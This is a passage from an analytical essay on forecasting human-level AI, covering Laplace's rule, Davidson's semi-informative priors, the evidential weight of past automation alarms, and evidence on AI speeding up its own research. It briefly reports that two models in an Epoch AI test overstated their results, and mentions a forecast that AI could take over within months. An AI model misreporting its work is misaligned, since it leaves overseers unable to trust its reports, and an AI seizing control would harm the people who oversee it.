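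Laplace's starting assumption matters less after 70 failures, but it is still implausible. Under it, an observer in 1956 would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is more optimistic than even Herbert Simon was.

The chance is also probably not the same in every trial. AI had a handful of researchers in 1956 and has many thousands now, with vastly faster computers. The four alarms concerned different machines, from tractors to neural networks. At least two came during or just after a recession, so they may have been wrong for the same reason. It isn't always clear what a failure is, either. Telephone operators did lose their jobs to machines in the 1920s and 1930s, but the whole period counts as a failure in a tally of national alarms.

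### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix some of these problems in 2021. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research and that it has not yet succeeded. He defines success as programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

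The main change replaces Laplace's 50% chance of success in the first year with a more realistic one. If the new chance is 1/*N*, and the observer again starts with one imaginary success, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). In Laplace's rule, *N* is 2.

Davidson prefers a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as a central estimate. At 1/300, an observer in 1956 would have expected a 25% chance of success within a century and even odds within about 300 years. He arrived at this range from four reference classes, and considers all the arguments fairly weak:

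- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggests about 1/300.
- **Technologies that researchers are trying to build now.** If ten of these would transform society, and we expect fewer than one every twenty years, each must have a first-year chance below about 1/100.
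- **Developments that have transformed work and society.** Assuming two in all of history, and allowing for faster technological progress today, he puts the upper limit at 1/130.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** Data from AI Impacts suggest that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year.

The last of these is now a good example of why it is risky to assume a constant chance, given how many open problems AI solved in 2026.

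If the first-year chance is 1/300, the chance of human-level AI in the ten years after 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%. A first-year chance of 1/1000 gives 0.9%, and 1/100 gives 5.6%. These figures are low mainly because the assumed first-year chance is low, not because of the record of failure. Seventy years of failure reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries is not surprised when it takes decades. The failures so far are therefore not enough to show that human-level AI has almost no chance of arriving soon.

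Davidson also counts trials in other ways, such as treating each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. Another method does the same with each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort is needed, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years might matter as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Both quantities were growing quickly. The number of AI papers, his stand-in for researchers, had grown about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had typically grown about 4%. Faster growth means more trials before 2036, and so a higher chance that one succeeds.

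These are his estimates of the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All methods combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

A simple average of the methods would give too much weight to those that gave a high chance of success by 2020, since it didn't happen. Davidson illustrates this with a button that makes a popping sound on 80% of presses if a coin landed heads and on 1% if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the chance that the coin landed heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. His central estimate also includes an initial 10% chance that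 human-level AI is impossible, and it puts the chance of achieving human-level AI by 2100 at 20%.

The published estimate closest to the situation in 2026 assumes that human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. This assumption lowers the central estimate of its probability by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. But the estimate uses forecasts of computing power made in 2021. Davidson's cautious scenario put the cost of the most expensive training run in 2036 at $100 million, and OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

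Early years of failure are weaker evidence than recent ones because technology changed very slowly for most of history. People have wanted machines to do their work since ancient times, and if every year since 5000 BC counts as an equal trial, Davidson's estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 falls to about 0.2%, whichever of his preferred starting probabilities one uses. When he weights each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 amount to only 139 modern ones, and the chance rises to between 1% and 5%. The same correction applies when adding centuries of old worries about machines to the list of false alarms.

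### Criticisms of the method

Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written as one of three academic reviewers of the work, begins by contrasting mathematical papers that state their key assumptions at the start with those that scatter them throughout. The most important assumption in the work he reviewed is the first-year chance. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 changes the result about sixfold, and no data show which value is right.

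The calculation is useful for checking how much pessimism the past failures can justify, but it treats research as a series of separate attempts. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method published by Epoch AI, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone give it a probability. The reader was too harsh in calling the approach "useless", but right that research doesn't work this way. Nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tried models in which several problems have to be solved, either in any order or one after another. They gave much lower chances for the first few years, but after several decades they mostly agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two.

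A single probability also doesn't show how little evidence supports it. We would assign a 50% chance of heads both to a coin we know is fair and to a coin we know nothing about, but a few tosses should change our estimate only for the second. The range from 1% to 18% is more informative than the central estimate of 8%, but it covers only the possibilities Davidson thought to include.

The most serious limitation, a deliberate one, is that the person in isolation does not know what AI systems can do. Davidson wrote in 2021 that this probably made the near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were far from human-level AI. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous theorems and speeding up AI research, so the estimates are now probably too low. He intended the method as a starting point before considering such evidence, so it is a mistake to quote its result as a complete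 forecast.

### What false alarms are evidence of

Past alarms are also relevant to someone who has already estimated, from other evidence, the chance that a transformation is near. They can help that person decide how much to change the estimate after noticing that many people are sounding the alarm.

Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

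$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of an alarm if a transformation is near}}{\text{chance of an alarm if it is not}}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that alarms occur in 95% of the periods just before a real transformation and in 40% of other periods. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a transformation by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If the chance was 10% beforehand (odds of 1 to 9), it rises to about 21% (odds of about 0.26 to 1).

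Of 1,000 such periods, 100 come just before a transformation, and 95 of these have an alarm, as do 360 of the other 900. Nearly four out of five of the 455 alarms are therefore false. Even so, a period with an alarm is about twice as likely as the average period to come just before a transformation.

The more common false alarms are, the less we learn from a new one:

| Alarms in ordinary periods | Chance before the alarm | Chance after it |
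|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 40% | 10% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 12% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, people sound the alarm equally often whether or not a transformation is coming, so an alarm is not evidence either way and the chance stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if alarms were rarer before real transformations than at other times, which is hard to believe.

The long record of false alarms is therefore a good reason to ignore the fact that many people are worried, but not to think a transformation less likely than the other evidence suggests. Failures can separately lower the estimate through Laplace's rule or Davidson's version of it, because each year without the event is some evidence that it is hard to bring about. But if the 10% already reflects these failures, lowering it again because the earlier warnings were wrong would count them twice.

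Four of the ten decades from the 1920s to the 2010s had a major alarm about automation, which fits the illustrative figure of 40%, though the count depends on what qualifies as major. The illustrative 95% is a guess, because no transformation of the predicted kind has happened and nobody has seen what precedes one. Alarms tend to follow rising unemployment, so one that comes while most people have work, as in 1927 or 2026, may be rarer in ordinary periods and therefore somewhat stronger evidence of a coming transformation. The adjustment for this should be small, because any alarm can be made to look unusual by adding enough details to its description.

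### How the record is selected

Any event that has not yet happened has a record of only failures, whether it is a year away or a century away. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. At the start of 2026, after 166 full years without a proof, Laplace's rule gave a chance of 1/168, or 0.6%, that a proof would appear that year, and a proof did appear in 2026.

A single surprise does not refute the rule, since most problems open in any given year stayed open. But it shows why "it has never happened before" is weak evidence on its own. The useful information is how many real attempts have failed and how hard the problem seemed at first.

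A list of successes has the opposite fault. The 11 technologies in Davidson's first reference class all worked, and the list leaves out failed goals such as perpetual motion and turning lead into gold. It can therefore show how long success takes, but not how often attempts succeed.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* used a selection effect to argue that a typical person who asks when AI will arrive should expect the answer to be "soon". Far more people think about the question as the date gets closer, and if their number grows exponentially until then, about half of them live within the last doubling period before AI arrives. This argument deserves little weight, because interest in AI was also growing quickly in 1985, and anyone who used the same reasoning then would have been wrong.

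Selective memory also distorts the record. Confident forecasts that failed make good stories, so people quote them more often than cautious ones that came true. Suppose half of 100 forecasts are correct, and later writers quote 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. Readers will see 30 failures and five successes, and conclude that forecasters are wrong 86% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the effect is visible in the real record. Nearly all the famous AI predictions of the 1950s and 1960s failed, while close to half of the forecasts came true in lists that researchers checked in full, such as Wise's and Albright's. The bias can also favour forecasters, because people who sell predictions like to advertise their successes.

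### What each reference class can answer

The main reference classes give these estimates:

| Reference class | Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Past alarms about automation | 1 in 6 | Will the next alarm prove right? |
| Years of AI research | 1% to 12% over ten years | When might human-level AI arrive, ignoring what AI can already do? |
| Technology forecasts of all kinds | Close to half in two of the checked lists | How often does a predicted technology appear? |
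| Forecasts about computing and communication | About 80% | How often is that true of computers and their uses? |
| Famous AI predictions of the 1950s and 1960s | 2 to 22 times the predicted wait | How late were the ones that came true? |
| Transformations of work and society | Below about 7% a decade | How often does anything so large happen? |
| Mechanised farming | 41% fewer farm workers in 17 years | How fast can a transformation remove jobs once it is under way? |

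Averaging these numbers makes no sense because they measure different things. The 80% for computing and the 1 in 6 for alarms can both be correct. Computers did become cheap and common, as forecasters in 1967 expected, and this did not cause mass unemployment. The 80% is also weak evidence about predictions of machines that match human thought.

Delay ratios apply only if the predicted event eventually happens. If someone predicts human-level AI in five years, a ratio of 4 would put it 20 years away, while the ratio of 0.2 from recent forecasts about mathematics would put it one year away. A spread this large mainly justifies wide uncertainty about dates.

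Mechanised farming is the most useful example of a transformation that did happen. It eventually reduced farm work to a tiny share of American jobs, but even in one of the fastest periods, from 1947 to 1964, the number of people working on farms fell by only about 3% a year, and most of the workforce moved to other jobs. An observer who predicted that machines would do nearly all the farm work would have been right, but would have been wrong to expect permanent mass unemployment.

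Farming also shows that the base rate depends on how we define success. A list of alarms about mass unemployment leaves farming out, though few changes in work have been larger. If success means that machines took over most of the work in a major part of the economy, farming counts as one. Laplace's rule then gives 2/7, or 29%, for one success and four failures, instead of 1/6. That figure is no more reliable, because we would be adding farming after seeing how it turned out.

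## Whether past episodes are a fair guide to current AI

All of these base rates apply to current AI only if it resembles the machines behind the earlier alarms. Some economists and computer scientists think it does, and expect it to change work over decades, as electricity did. Others think AI may be able to do all office work before 2028. People who expect gradual change mostly cite jobs and productivity, while those who expect a break from the past mostly cite what AI systems can do.

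### The case for continuity

For more than a decade, Robin Hanson has cited repeated past alarms about automation as a reason to doubt new ones. "Many have cried this wolf before," he wrote in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), a review of a book that predicted robots would soon leave most adults without jobs. Hanson had left graduate school in physics to work on AI during one of those waves, in the 1980s. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he listed other booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. He said that each time, people had mainly pointed to impressive demonstrations.

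Besides the past alarms, Hanson cited the rate at which machines had displaced jobs, which by his account had been fairly steady even though computers had been getting cheaper for 70 years. If many jobs required about the same computing power, machines should have taken them over at around the same time, once that much power became affordable. He inferred that jobs vary widely in the power they require, and saw no reason to expect a large group of them to be automated together soon. That conclusion is reasonable if each job needs its own program, but much less so if a single system can learn many jobs at once.

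He also bet on his views, risking $1,200 at 12-to-1 odds that workers' share of American income would not fall below 40% by 2025, and $1,000 at 20-to-1 that computers and electronics would not exceed 5% of the economy. Bets at those odds break even only if they win 92% and 95% of the time. He was right on both, since workers still received more than half of income in 2025 and computer hardware remained far below 5% of the economy.

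His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive looks much weaker. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human ability in 20 years, and a typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, and he thought a broadly capable machine would take longer still. In 2019 he still expected it to take at least a century, and perhaps several. The calculation assumes a constant pace, and progress in language and mathematics has since been far faster, though nobody can show that the estimate is wrong until such a machine exists.

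Hanson also told AI Impacts that long-serving researchers were the best source on how close AI was, and that he would be very surprised if a broadly experienced one said "We're almost there". By November 2026 some experienced researchers were saying nearly that. The evidence he trusted most has therefore changed, though optimism is also easier to find during a boom.

The Economist argued in May 2026, in an article that Infobae republished in Spanish, that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, because no technology has ever spread quickly enough to cause it. In 2012 the economist Robert Gordon found that output per head in the world's leading economy had never grown by more than 2.5% a year since 1300. Countries that grew faster were catching up with a richer one. If new technology raises output slowly, it should also destroy jobs slowly.

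By this account, even the Industrial Revolution was gradual. In 1830 Britain used only about 160,000 horsepower, as much as 1,000 modern cars. Employment rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. Real wages barely grew between 1790 and 1840, but they had grown no faster in the half-century before. The Economist attributes the slow growth mostly to war and grain tariffs, which raised food prices. In the mid-twentieth century, American workers moved between industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate, while their wages rose.

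Past episodes may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Steam engines and tractors had to be built and paid for one at a time, while a company can offer a new AI model to all its customers on the same day. The best answer to this objection is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate four steps: better methods, products that use them, adoption by users, and the slower changes to firms and laws that let an economy benefit. They think the later steps move only as fast as people and institutions change, however good the methods become. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work.

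Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't use the term to mean that AI will be unimportant. They expect its largest effects to take decades, and expect many people to spend their working days directing and checking AI systems. They cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

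### The case for a break

People who expect AI to break with the past can accept most of this history, but they doubt that displaced workers will again find tasks that machines cannot do. If AI can learn the new tasks too, new demand will create work for AI systems instead of people.

They now forecast that this might happen very soon. Lifland and colleagues say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 they all expected this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This is a claim about capability, and employers could take much longer to use such systems.

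They reached 2027 by extending several recent trends:

- the pace at which AI's research judgement was improving, which gives the end of 2027
- the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, which gives late 2027
- AI company staff's own reports of how much faster AI made them, which gives mid-2028

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence and rely heavily on one company.

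The group's forecasts have also moved a lot:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The "AI 2027" scenario has AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027 |
| December 2025 | The group's model puts superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, moves the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
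| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The December figure comes from The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, which also quotes Kokotajlo as saying he already expected a date later than 2027 when the scenario appeared. The April 2026 change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising a forecast on new evidence is better than defending it, but forecasts that shift by years within months are not precise. One METR report caused much of the latest shift.

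Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

The journalist Dylan Matthews dismissed such warnings in 2015 and now regrets it. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he explains that he had assumed universities, insurers and banks would be preparing if a huge change were likely. They turned out to be poor at foreseeing it, so their calm today is weak evidence that nothing is coming. But Matthews now works for a foundation that funds AI safety, and picking out a group after its largest prediction has come true makes its record look better than if the group had been chosen beforehand. He is still extremely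 sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year.

### Which differences are new?

People have claimed most of these differences before. In 1964 the Triple Revolution committee wrote that computers were spreading into services, cost little compared with a worker's wage and were raising output unusually fast. Claiming that a technology differs from earlier ones is therefore not evidence that it does.

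The clearest difference between current AI and earlier machines is probably its breadth. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would soon do any work a person could, but the programs he knew each did one thing. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and answer questions about a contract. This makes it more plausible that AI could take over new tasks as they appear, at least in work that people do at a computer. It is much weaker evidence about manual work, where robots still struggle.

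Relying on measured trends is less new. In the 1980s the planners of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme correctly extrapolated the speed of computers, but the intelligence they expected did not follow. Current measures are closer to real work than computer speed was. METR's best-known measure is how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

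The last figure has a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and that the graph covers only software. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Even the AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length, if any, would correspond to a fully automated programmer.

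Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and work is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that the length of real tasks models could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap may not close quickly, even though a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. The benchmark trend is real, but it is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job.

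The sceptics' strongest comparison with the 1960s is productivity. The 1966 Commission looked for evidence of a technological revolution in output per hour and did not find it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". By the Commission's test, 2026 looks no more revolutionary than 1966. But productivity statistics record only what businesses have already done with a technology, so they cannot rule out that AI has recently become able to do far more.

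### Will adoption stay slow?

Hanson once thought revenue would show whether past episodes were a fair guide to machine learning. In *This AI boom will also bust*, he argued that if machine learning were about to remake the economy, it should already be earning huge sums in many industries. He had heard instead that most projects did worse than older methods would have, and he concluded that the boom would soon end.

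The boom grew instead, with combined revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rising almost fivefold in 2025. The highest count of AI revenue in spring 2026 was about $60 billion a year, or around 0.05% of world output. If that revenue doubled every year, it would reach 1% in about four years; at the three companies' 2025 pace, it would take less than two. By Hanson's test, the growth rate therefore supports a break from past episodes, although AI revenue is still small enough to fit the earlier pattern.

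The Economist suggests watching whether American output per head grows faster than Gordon's ceiling of 2.5%. This is a good indicator, but the ceiling applies only to averages over long periods. Output per head grew by more than 3% a year between 1960 and 1969. Building data centres can also raise growth even if nobody uses AI productively, and Furman estimates that it has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%.

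One or two good years would therefore prove little. Five years of growth above 4%, without a war or a recovery from a slump to explain them, would be strong evidence that AI was spreading faster than earlier technologies. If growth stayed below 2.5% into the 2030s while AI kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about adoption. The 1966 Commission reported lags of up to 15 years before half of an industry's firms adopted a new technology, so it may take a while to know which is the case.

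### Will new work still need people?

By most measures, employment was still holding up in 2026. Infobae reports that unemployment in the OECD's mostly rich member countries was 5%, and that the United States had more people than ever working in industries exposed to AI, such as law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the country to add 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034, an increase of 3%. This projection is weak evidence because the Bureau starts by assuming how many people will be unemployed. Studies of young workers in exposed occupations are less reassuring, though they disagree about whether AI is to blame.

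Hanson proposed tracking how many jobs machines displace each year, and said that an unusually high and rising rate would worry him. By his rough estimate, the rate would still be within the historical range if driverless vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades. It would be clearly outside that range only if machines also displaced another ten occupations of that size over the same period. Around four million Americans drive for a living, so that would be more than 40 million jobs, or about a quarter of all US jobs.

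A change could fall below that threshold and still matter a great deal to workers. The threshold also counts only lost jobs, while the argument about new tasks concerns where displaced workers go next. If displaced customer-service workers find jobs at similar pay and, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, companies hire people to supervise AI, the old pattern is holding. The pattern has broken if companies expand into new services and give the new work to AI from the start. In national statistics, a break would look like fast productivity growth with weak wages and rising profits, the early signs The Economist names.

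The Economist also expects any disruption to appear in a recession, when firms cut their least productive jobs. But unemployment rises in every recession, so the recovery would be more informative. If output passed its old peak while employment in occupations exposed to AI kept falling across many industries, that would suggest a break from past episodes. Some caution would still be sensible, because by 1940 output had also recovered while employment had not, and a wartime labour shortage soon followed.

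### Will AI speed up its own research?

The forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on whether better AI speeds up the building of still better AI. If it does, as I. J. Good expected in the 1960s, past rates of progress will be a poor guide to future ones. Good had no such effect to measure. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion, so the important question is how large the effect is now.

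The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which means AI alone sped up progress by about 1.7 times. People still directed the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

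Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's caveats about its conclusion. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

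Another plausible explanation is that Anthropic had a one-off gain from training models to reason at length, as OpenAI did a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this kind of training. Nobody credited AI assistants then, because they were not good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for the view that training methods matter. Progress sped up on most of its measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on one, perhaps because that measure gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions.

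OpenAI's own data show a sharper change. The company tracks loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, called a token:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, began solving long-standing mathematical problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

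Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. But the earlier decline was uneven, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone equalled more than three years of decline at the old average rate.

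This is good evidence that progress has sped up, but not that AI is the reason. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to build larger models for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fast pace may not last.

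Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Broad capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

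AI does much worse when it has to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar test that METR ran on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. With a budget of up to $10,000, the best of six AI models achieved a 1.5% improvement, equivalent to about $3,750 of human effort.

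These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, since an assistant can double a team's pace without being able to replace the team. The companies also have stronger models than the ones in these tests. But the results are evidence against the idea that in 2026 AI was already close to doing research without people. AI would have to get better at this very quickly for the forecasts of 2027 to come true.

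If the pace at Anthropic doubles again by the end of 2027 without faster growth in computing power, that would be hard to explain as a one-off gain from reasoning training. The same would be true if an AI system repeatedly invented training methods as good as the best human ones it had not seen. If the pace levels off at about twice the old rate, or new models keep failing tests like Epoch AI's, the sceptics will have the better explanation. OpenAI has also set a target of building an AI researcher by March 2028.
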